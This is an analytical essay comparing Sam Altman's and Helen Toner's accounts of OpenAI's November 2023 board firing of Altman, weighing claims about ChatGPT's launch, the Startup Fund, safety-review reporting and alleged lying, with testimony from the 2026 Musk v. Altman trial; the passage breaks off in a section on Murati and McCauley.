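# Sam Altman's and Helen Toner's Accounts of the 2023 OpenAI Firing

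## The firing of November 2023 and the two accounts of it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board of directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday he had his job back, and all but one of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Altman and Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired him, later gave long public accounts of the events that overlap less than one might expect. Altman spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024, and Toner spoke to Bilawal Sidhu on The TED AI Show that May.

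### Why a nonprofit board could fire him

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches or outdoes people at most mental work), benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the research this required, so in 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. The nonprofit still controlled the whole organisation, and OpenAI (2023) described it as the governing body for all of OpenAI's activities when announcing the firing. The nonprofit's directors therefore had final authority over who ran the business.

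The investors had no comparable say. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but had no seat on the board. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, OpenAI's did not answer to shareholders who could vote them out for firing a popular chief executive. The independent directors held no equity in the company, which was meant to keep their own wealth from influencing their judgement about the mission.

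The former board had six members. Three were Altman; Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in November 2018; and Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman, and four votes out of six were enough. They also removed Brockman as chair but meant him to stay on as an employee.

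The four directors gave their reason in a single sentence. After what they called a deliberative review, they had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered their oversight of the company. The charge is narrower than much of the later commentary suggests. The directors did not accuse Altman of a crime, blame him for a dangerous product, or say that he had lied.

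They also gave no example, so nobody outside the board could judge whether the charge was fair. Even Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch whom the board appointed interim chief executive that Sunday, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### From the firing to the TED interview

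- 17 November 2023: The four directors fire Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive.
- 19 November: The board replaces Murati with Shear.
- 20 November: Microsoft announces that it has hired Altman, and OpenAI's staff threaten to follow him.
- 21 November: Shear's tenure ends with the deal for Altman's return.
- 8 March 2024: The law firm WilmerHale's review of the firing closes, and OpenAI publishes a summary.
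- 18 March: Fridman releases his interview with Altman.
- 28 May: The TED AI Show releases its interview with Toner. Bret Taylor, who had become chair of OpenAI's board after the firing, replies the same day.

Altman spoke ten days after the WilmerHale review closed and ten weeks before Toner did, so he was not answering her. She had said little in public until then, and Sidhu explains in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that she had kept quiet on advice while the inquiry was running. It would be unfair to read Altman's silence about her examples as evasion, since she had not yet given them, but the directors' own charge had been public for four months.

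### Altman's account

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, the conversation about the board starts a minute in and lasts about seventeen minutes. Altman calls the events the most painful professional experience of his life, and he spends much of the conversation recounting the weekend. The board fired him on Friday afternoon, and he could get few answers. After a short period of "confusion and rage" he started planning a small research effort of his own. On Saturday morning two directors called to ask whether he would talk about coming back. The low point came on Sunday evening, when he thought a deal was close and the board named another interim CEO instead.

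Fridman asks whether the directors had deliberated rigorously or a few conversations had just escalated. Altman does not describe the deliberations. He says the directors are "well-meaning people on the whole" and that people make suboptimal decisions under stress and time pressure. He adds that OpenAI would need a board and a team that could work under pressure.

Altman also describes problems with the board as a whole. It had shrunk from nine members to six over about a year, and he says "we couldn't agree on who to add". Altman was a director himself, and so a party to the deadlock. Few of the members had much experience of sitting on boards. Unless other rules are set, he says, directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves". He sees some good in that, but would prefer a board that answered, as far as possible, to the world as a whole. He wanted members of the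 new board to be chosen in groups, to add expertise in nonprofits, in running companies, and in law and governance at the same time.

Later, Altman calls the whole thing "a perfect storm of weirdness" and a preview of what will happen as the stakes rise. When Fridman asks whether it made him more hesitant to trust people, he says it did. He describes himself as an extremely trusting person who had always accepted getting "a little bit screwed" now and then so that he could live with his guard down. The firing shocked him out of that, and he dislikes the change. He adds that one could say all kinds of things about how far he should have trusted the directors or what he should have done differently, but he does not say what he might have done. He comes no closer than this to discussing his own conduct towards them in this part of the interview.

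Inexperience and time pressure could explain why the directors handled the dismissal badly, but they do not explain why four directors wanted to dismiss Altman in the first place. An inexperienced board can mishandle a decision that it had good reason to make. In the chapter on the board, Altman describes how the firing felt and what he thought was wrong with the board. Fridman never asks about the directors' published reason, which was that Altman had not been candid with them, and Altman does not bring it up.

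About eighty minutes later, Fridman asks Altman whether he would trust himself with the power that building AGI would bring. Altman answers that neither he nor anyone else should have total control over OpenAI or AGI, and he returns to the firing. He says he at first accepted the dismissal as the will of the board, although he thought it a really bad decision. He later fought it, and he believes he can defend doing so. But he grants that while the board had the legal ability to fire him, "in practice, it didn't quite work", and he calls this its own kind of governance failure. He admits that this makes it harder to look Fridman in the eye and say that the board can just fire him. He says he has never had or wanted super-voting control (shares with extra votes), and that governments need to set the rules.

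OpenAI's board in 2023 could answer to no one, as he complained earlier, and still be unable to make a dismissal last. No one had the formal power to overrule the directors, but the company they controlled consisted largely of its staff, who could leave.

### Toner's cumulative argument

Toner says the board's job was to put the public mission ahead of profit and investors' interests, and that almost everything the directors knew about the company reached them through Altman, its chief executive. She says that for years he made their job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events and in some cases "outright lying to the board". She gives a handful of examples, including the launch of ChatGPT, the ownership of a venture fund and the company's safety processes.

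Toner's case rests on the combined effect of these incidents. She concedes that Altman could always produce an innocuous-sounding explanation for each one, such as that it was no big deal or that somebody had misread it. But after years of this, all four directors had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". A board that cannot believe its main source of information cannot supervise the company, whatever the truth about a particular incident. In the autumn of 2023, mostly in October, executives brought the directors their own complaints and some documents to support them. The directors discussed the matter intensively for several weeks and decided that OpenAI needed a different chief executive.

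The reasoning is sound in form, because several pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. Suppose an incident is twice as likely under a habitually evasive chief executive as under an honest but careless one. One such incident should barely change a fair-minded director's view, but five, if they are independent, multiply the odds of evasiveness by thirty-two. Explaining the incidents away one at a time therefore does little to help Altman's side, because the explanations have to be credible as a set.

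The incidents may not count as separate evidence, though, because people who have begun to distrust a colleague will read his next ambiguous act in the worst light. Toner's chronology gives some support to this worry. She says that her last example, a quarrel over a research paper she had co-written, happened in late October, when the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman. She also says they told almost no one beforehand apart from their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine them if he found out. Secrecy was a reasonable precaution against a man they believed to be manipulative, but it left him no chance to answer the whole list of incidents before the vote.

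Toner claims both that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them and that he lied, and the second claim needs more proof. The first may be enough to justify replacing a chief executive, and carelessness would justify it nearly as well as deceit. The second requires evidence that he knew what he was saying was false. The announcement of November 2023 committed the directors only to the first claim, but Toner makes both in the TED interview.

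### Where the accounts meet

| Subject | Altman, March 2024 | Toner, May 2024 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of the decision | Time pressure leads people to decide badly | The directors talked intensively for several weeks | Contradiction |
| Root of the trouble | A small, inexperienced board that answered to no one | Altman's conduct over years; the directors' personalities were not the problem | Contradiction |
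| Trust | The firing made him slower to trust others | The directors could no longer trust him | Different questions |
| What a board needs | Experience, and a sturdier structure | Accurate information from the chief executive | Different questions |
| The board before the firing | Its members could not agree on new directors | The directors were trying to repair its processes | Agreement |
| Surprise | The firing caught him off guard | The directors told almost no one in advance | Agreement |
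| Outside rules | Governments should set rules for AGI | Governments should set some rules for AI | Agreement |

Toner is better placed than Altman to describe the pace of the decision, since she took part in the discussions and he did not, but she also has an interest in presenting them as careful. Fridman had asked Altman about the deliberations, but Altman's remark about time pressure is general enough that he may have meant the chaotic weekend as much as the weeks before it.

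Altman and Toner disagree about whether the board's inexperience or Altman's lack of candour led to the firing. This disagreement is harder to settle because both criticisms could be true. Toner anticipates Altman's answer when she says that he "would love" to portray the problem as one of personalities on the board, and she points to complaints about him in earlier jobs.

### The Musk trial

Both of them have since testified under oath, in a lawsuit about something else. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. On 5 August 2024 he filed a federal suit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, and he later added Microsoft. His complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. On the eve of trial Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed to his request to narrow the case, as Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*,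 reported. His fraud claims went. Two claims against OpenAI and its founders remained for the jury:

- breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had taken money given for a charitable purpose and turned it to another;
- unjust enrichment, meaning that they had unfairly profited by doing so.

Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He wanted the court to order payment of up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the for-profit structure.

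Musk's lawyers used the firing as evidence about Altman's character. They presented hours of testimony on it, and their lead counsel, Steven Molo, argued that it called into question Altman's integrity and his commitment to the mission, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The case did not require a ruling on whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

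The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk, Brockman, Taylor and Altman testified in person. Sutskever testified on 11 May, the same day as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman day 9 Microsoft, OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership*, 2026). The jury saw Toner, McCauley and Murati only on video. The reporter for The Mendocino Voice (2026) found McCauley nervous and at times halting in the deposition segments the jury watched.

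Some of this testimony bears directly on the two interviews. In the video that Fortune (2026) described, Toner kept to her cumulative argument and said the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" among themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing. That makes a snap decision seem less likely, though it dates only one director's doubts, not the deliberations of all four. KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom show that on 12 May Altman addressed the charge that Fridman had not put to him, telling the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings.

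On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. According to FindLaw, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counting back from the filing date gives cut-offs of 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had known enough to sue long before then. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to decide the point herself because it was a dispute of fact.

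Chakraborty reports in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that the jurors answered yes to the two questions on whether the time to sue had run out. They then followed the verdict form's instructions and skipped the rest, including every question about the liability of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was substantive and not technical, referring to Musk's delay and his motives for suing.

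So the jury decided nothing about the firing. Both cut-off dates fall more than a year before November 2023, and the jurors did not have to choose between Altman's account and Toner's. Neither OpenAI nor Altman's critics can fairly cite the verdict as a finding on whether he was candid with his board. *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that Musk said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers had already said that there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding on the dates.

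## What the board was not told about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund and safety reviews

Toner accuses Altman both of lying to the board and of withholding information that he knew, or should have known, the directors would want to hear. She says he withheld information about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund, but not that he lied about them. She goes further on OpenAI's safety processes, saying he gave the directors inaccurate information.

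To show that Altman withheld something, Toner would need to establish that the board expected to be told, and boards never write down much of what they expect to hear. Altman replied in May 2024 that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events, without specifying in that sentence which recollections he meant.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner says the directors had no advance notice and learned of it on Twitter. She added in her video deposition that she had seen screenshots there, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

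Altman appears to accept this. In the reply quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim review written soon after the interview, he says OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as low-key research and "did not expect what happened to happen". GPT-3.5, the language model behind it, had already been available for about eight months. He also says the company had talked a lot with its board about a release plan and was working out how to release GPT-4, a newer model it had finished training, gradually. The Decoder reported that Taylor and Larry Summers, who both joined the board after the firing, made the same point about the age of GPT-3.5.

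Some evidence supports what Altman says about release plans. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) quotes Toner's sworn deposition, in which she said the directors saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. On 1 October that year, Altman emailed the board about a plan to release a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced part of the email, which came out in the lawsuit. So Altman did discuss releases with the board, at least sometimes.

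Neither the demonstration nor the email was about the ChatGPT launch, though. The chatbot may simply not have been in the plan when the directors discussed it. Willison quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 and reversed course in November, after the alternatives had failed to catch on inside the company. A late change of mind would explain why the directors had not heard about ChatGPT in October. It would not explain why nobody wrote to them in November. The email is also a little awkward for Altman, because it shows that he thought a fairly modest model worth raising with the board before its release. (That plan involved a change in open-source strategy, which gave him an extra reason to raise it.)

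Altman's description of the launch as low-key is well supported. In a post that day, he called ChatGPT "very much a research release". The Atlantic, quoted in the same review of Toner's interview, reported that many employees not directly involved did not realise the launch had happened, including some who worked on safety. Some who did know ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. People who hear today that the board learned of ChatGPT on Twitter naturally but unfairly to Altman picture the product it later became.

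The review concluded in 2024 that Toner's claim was true but not clearly a big deal. It argued that the launch would count as misconduct only if it had broken a rule or expectation the board had set, and nobody had made such a rule public.

The trial produced new testimony on this point but no rule requiring Altman to tell the board. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, told the court that she and the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern that something so big had happened "without any semblance of board communication". She said it was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. She must have been using "entire" loosely, since Altman and Brockman were also on the board. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. The Verge reporters also noticed that her answers on the stand often differed slightly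 from those in her deposition. But McCauley, when asked in her own deposition, agreed that Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT was one of the incidents behind the firing.

If Zilis is right, the directors believed they should have known, but that does not show that Altman knew they expected notice and launched without giving it. Toner's testimony makes this harder to show, because she said the news had not surprised her: "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) also connects this remark with ChatGPT, while Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* connects it with the later release of GPT-4. Toner inferred that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", but one could equally infer that the directors had long tolerated poor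 information without specifying what they had to be told.

On its own, launching ChatGPT without telling the board looks like a procedural failure that the directors could have handled with a reprimand and a written rule about notice. It matters more because, once the directors had complained, Altman could no longer assume they didn't mind, which makes later omissions harder to excuse.

### Who owned the Startup Fund

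The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, puts its size at $175 million. Because the fund carried OpenAI's name, one would have assumed that OpenAI owned it. Toner says Altman owned it and did not tell the board, even though he "constantly" presented himself as an independent director with no financial stake in OpenAI.

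A fund's legal owner has title to it and therefore control over how it is run, while somebody with a financial interest gets a share of the profits or fees. The same person usually has both, but a trustee legally owns property whose income belongs to other people. OpenAI's account puts Altman in roughly the trustee's position. The company said in February 2024 that it had wanted to get started quickly, that putting the fund in his name was the easiest way given the company's structure, and that it had "always intended for this to be temporary". OpenAI also said that there was "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". Altman no longer owned the fund by the time Toner spoke, having given up control of it in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

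Toner testified that the directors learned by accident who owned the Startup Fund. At a dinner, other founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund was set up and whether it created conflicts of interest with OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board, including Altman, to find out, and the directors learned who the owner was in the exchange that followed. They first worried about fairness to OpenAI's investors, because the company was contributing to the fund and its engineers were giving time and expertise to the start-ups in it, while any gains might go to somebody else.

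They then worried about Altman's place on the board. Toner testified that he sat there as a supposedly independent director, "meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI". By that definition, even a chief executive could count as independent if he had no stake. A nonprofit board that was supposed to put the mission ahead of money had good reason to care whether Altman qualified, because Brockman and Sutskever both held large stakes in OpenAI. Four of the six directors in November 2023 had no financial interest in the company if Altman was counted as independent, but only three if he was not.

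Toner said under oath that the directors learned Altman "had a financial stake in the fund", but OpenAI says he had none. The review of Toner's interview points out that OpenAI made its statement during an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, when a lie would have been risky. Both sides may be describing the same arrangement, since someone who owns a fund on paper may be entitled to money he never intends to take. The fund's legal agreements would probably settle the matter, but neither side has quoted them in public.

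It is also unclear exactly what Altman claimed about himself. The review found no public statement by him that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. The nearest was his reply at a 2023 hearing, after Senator John Kennedy remarked that he must make a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Equity means shares in the company itself, so this could be true whatever he owned in the fund. Toner may have meant things he said to the directors in private, but she has not quoted any.

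If Altman only held title to the Startup Fund, he withheld a fact that the directors should have had. If he stood to profit from it and told them he had no financial interest, he told them something false. I would not give him the benefit of the doubt on disclosure in either case.

A director who counts as independent should disclose a connection like this even if no rule requires it, so the omission is more serious than the silence about ChatGPT. However, the fund is not among the six incidents that a lawyer put to McCauley in her deposition as reasons for the firing, though Heath describes that list as a minimum.

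### The safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft set up the Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before they reached users. OpenAI's directors relied heavily on these reviews because they worked part-time and could not judge a model themselves. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. The directors could ask whether a review had taken place and what it had found, but they had little else to go on if the chief executive's answer was wrong.

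In the TED interview, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". She gave no examples, so outsiders had little way to check the claim in 2024. Three incidents have since emerged from sworn testimony and Hagey's reporting.

The best known example involves Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. In a deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, the month of the firing.

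Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, she said that Kwon's account and Altman's were "not the same thing" and called the difference a "misalignment". That word is milder than "lie" and allows that Altman may have misunderstood Kwon. Murati had other complaints about Altman's management, but she wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Altman had to answer claims at the trial that he was a liar, but no reply from him to this particular account has come to light.

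Altman did not necessarily tell the directors what he told Murati. McCauley agreed in her deposition that his misrepresentation about the legal department was a factor in the firing, and added that "we saw screenshots to that effect". This suggests that the directors learned of the statement from someone else's messages. Piedmont Exedra does report, paraphrasing Toner's testimony, that Altman told the board GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review. He would have said this to the directors themselves if "the board" here means the board of directors and not the Deployment Safety Board. The paraphrase also differs from his statement to Murati because it does not mention the legal department.

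The witnesses also seem to disagree about whether GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed. Toner testified that it came out without a review. According to a brief summary by AI Directory, Murati said she made sure it went through the safety board anyway. If Murati is right, she prevented the practical harm, but that would not make Altman's statement to her any more accurate.

A clearer case of the directors themselves getting wrong information dates from the winter of 2022. According to Hagey, Altman told the board then that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's statement about the approvals was a factor in the firing.

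This is the strongest of the examples here because Altman made a specific claim to the directors that could be checked against the committee's decisions. The complaint about ChatGPT, by contrast, depends on an unwritten expectation. But there is no evidence of Altman's state of mind, and he might have misremembered or repeated a mistake by someone on his staff. The approval records are not public, and McCauley was answering a lawyer's question that already contained the allegation. Even an honest mistake, though, would have left the directors wrongly believing that two features had passed a review.

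Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and McCauley confirmed that this counted against him. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* calls the Indian deployment one of the red flags that led to the firing. Microsoft may bear most of the blame for skipping the review, but Altman was responsible for telling the directors once he knew. The public testimony does not establish when he found out.

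WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety did not drive the firing. That finding is compatible with the complaint about safety reviews, since a director can think a model harmless and still object to a false report that it has passed a review. Because the board could not test the models itself, such a report was more damaging than the failure to tell it about ChatGPT's launch or the legal ownership of the Startup Fund.

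## Whether Altman lied to directors and executives

Toner's most serious accusation is that in October 2023 Altman tried to push her off the board by lying to other directors. The accusation concerns his account of a private conversation with a colleague. A chief executive has less excuse for getting such a conversation wrong than for passing on a false report about a safety approval, because somebody may have briefed him badly about the approval.

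### The attempt to remove Toner

That month Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. It is about costly signals, which are promises or actions that would hurt a government or company that did not mean them. One case study compared OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Toner and her co-authors noted that researchers had welcomed OpenAI's published account of GPT-4's risks, but thought the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. Toner and her co-authors saw the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

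The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had emailed colleagues to say he had reprimanded Toner for the paper. He wrote that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, and that he thought the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work.

Altman's complaint had some merit, and Sutskever shared it. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025 that he found the article strange and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed Toner's departure with Altman and supported it, at least at one point. He then voted with her to fire Altman within six weeks of the article's publication.

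The dispute is over how Altman sought more support for removing Toner. Toner told The TED AI Show that he "started lying to other board members". The press had been more cautious in December 2023. The Wall Street Journal wrote that Altman had "left a misleading perception" that another director thought Toner should go. The New Yorker reported that some directors felt he had misrepresented them as backing her removal. The New York Times went furthest. Its sources said Altman had told directors that McCauley wanted Toner out, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that this differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

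Altman could have left a misleading perception through a hint or a careless summary, but the New York Times version requires him to have made a definite statement about McCauley. The sworn evidence is closer to the Times version. Heath reports that a lawyer asked McCauley whether one reason for the firing was Altman's "misrepresentation about you allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board", and she answered yes. Toner testified that Altman had told Sutskever another director was suggesting that Toner resign, and that the director denied it (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

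Sutskever supposedly heard the statement, but when OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked what he and Altman had said to each other about Toner leaving, he replied that he did not remember the specifics. McCauley can testify to what she told Altman, but not to what he told Sutskever. Altman might have taken a sympathetic remark of hers for agreement, or Sutskever might have made the message firmer as he passed it on. A lie would also have been risky, because the other directors could have just asked McCauley. Still, Altman had a motive. If Brockman was on his side, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made three votes out of six, and McCauley's would have been the fourth. Altman probably misreported her view, but there is less evidence that he did so knowingly.

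Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo from the board before he tried to remove Toner. In April 2023 he emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that ran on language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable when someone was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and Quora was not doing that. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave another reason, saying that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing communication difficulties inside OpenAI.

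Toner urged Altman to talk to D'Angelo before the board did anything more, and he agreed. She testified that she later learned he had either never had the conversation or had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director. Her account is limited evidence that Altman lied, because she was unsure what he said to D'Angelo, and if he broke his promise, it was a lie only if he never meant to keep it.

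Other complaints about the board's membership concern its independence more than Altman's honesty. Toner agreed under oath that he had stalled on adding an AI safety expert, and said he generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds instead. She also said he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to rejoin the board. She, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and he dropped the idea. The donation would have compromised Hurd's independence in overseeing Altman, but Altman raised it openly with the directors, so it is weak evidence that he deceived them.

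### What the executives told the directors

In the TED interview, Toner said that two executives had told the board they could not trust Altman and had described a toxic atmosphere. She said they used the phrase "psychological abuse", called him the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI, and sent screenshots of him "lying and being manipulative". She did not name the executives, but said they had since tried to minimise what they told the board.

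Lawyers for Murati and Sutskever had already issued denials in March 2024, when the New York Times reported on Murati's part in the firing. Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its actions. Murati told staff that she had given directors feedback only when they asked, and that Altman had heard all of it before. Sutskever's lawyer said claims that he had approached the board were "categorically false".

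Evidence from Toner and Sutskever weakens the denial made on Sutskever's behalf. Toner testified that a starting point for the decision to fire Altman was Sutskever reaching out to confide his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever said that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him to prepare the Sutskever memo. By then, he had already discussed its subject with them and told them that Altman lied.

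On the first page of his memo, Ilya Sutskever wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination." He sent the memo to the three independent directors by a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

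Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The headline of The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) goes further than his deposition, in which he did not say he had spent the year collecting evidence. His memo is therefore best read as a case against Altman. It may still be accurate, but there is little reason to expect that Sutskever looked for innocent explanations.

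Murati's denial may be literally accurate, since she could have given material to Sutskever and answered the directors' questions without approaching the board herself. But it leaves out a good deal. Sutskever testified that most or perhaps all of his screenshots came from her, that she had probably seen the finished memo, and that the two of them had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Toner said the directors' conversations with Murati were a significant factor in their decision. The later evidence supports Toner on the screenshots and the seriousness of the complaints, but she is still the only source for the phrase "psychological abuse".

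### How much Sutskever knew at first hand

Sutskever said he had included the screenshots to build a picture from "a large number of small pieces of evidence". Toner used the same cumulative reasoning in public, and it works only if the pieces are reasonably independent. Eddy spent much of her time in the deposition asking where he had got the screenshots.

| Allegation in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | What he did to check |
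|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported Jason Kwon's view on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with screenshots | Did not speak to Kwon |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying what Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, had told her | Did not ask Lightcap |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Screenshots from Murati | Did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had been present at meetings between them |
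| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly his own dealings with Altman | Knew his own side of it directly |

When asked why he had not spoken to the people the memo named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. The memo suggested that the directors talk to several other employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had and recalled no discussion of it.

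Murati was the source for three of these incidents, so they are not three independent reports of dishonesty. Screenshots reduce this problem because they preserve the actual messages, but Murati chose which ones to pass on.

Sutskever now acknowledges some of this. He said he had once thought he knew whether Altman supported a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but in hindsight had not known. He told Eddy that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. Although he criticised his method, he did not withdraw the allegation. When she asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

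The Pachocki episode is better evidence because Sutskever was one of the two people Altman allegedly told different things. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he regarded this as lying, but Sutskever's lawyer objected and he never answered. A manager who gives two subordinates incompatible assurances may be deceiving both, or he may be avoiding an argument and hoping to sort things out later. Another entry looks even less like lying because it describes indecision. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands by Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher, to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired.

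People other than Murati also made such complaints. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on memos by Sutskever and by Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei's complaints make it harder to attribute all the accusations to Murati, although he now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

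Sutskever had money at stake too, but it gave him a reason to go easy on Altman. Heath reports that he held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares in November 2023. Sutskever testified that he still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Even so, at the Musk trial he confirmed what he had written about Altman lying. He also told the court that nobody could achieve a "grand goal" such as building safe AGI with Altman behaving as he did, according to The Star.

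In November 2023, within days of the firing, Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the board's actions and backed Altman's return. Altman's defenders can reasonably ask how bad the lying was if the man who documented it wanted him back so soon. But Sutskever said he feared OpenAI would be destroyed, and he could have feared that without changing his mind about Altman's honesty.

### Murati and McCauley on trust

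Murati apparently shared her complaints with Altman more than a year before the firing, in a document dated 30 September 2022. She wrote that constant panic over projects and people "generates chaos and churn". She also objected to hearing about his concerns from others and asked him to bring them to her directly.

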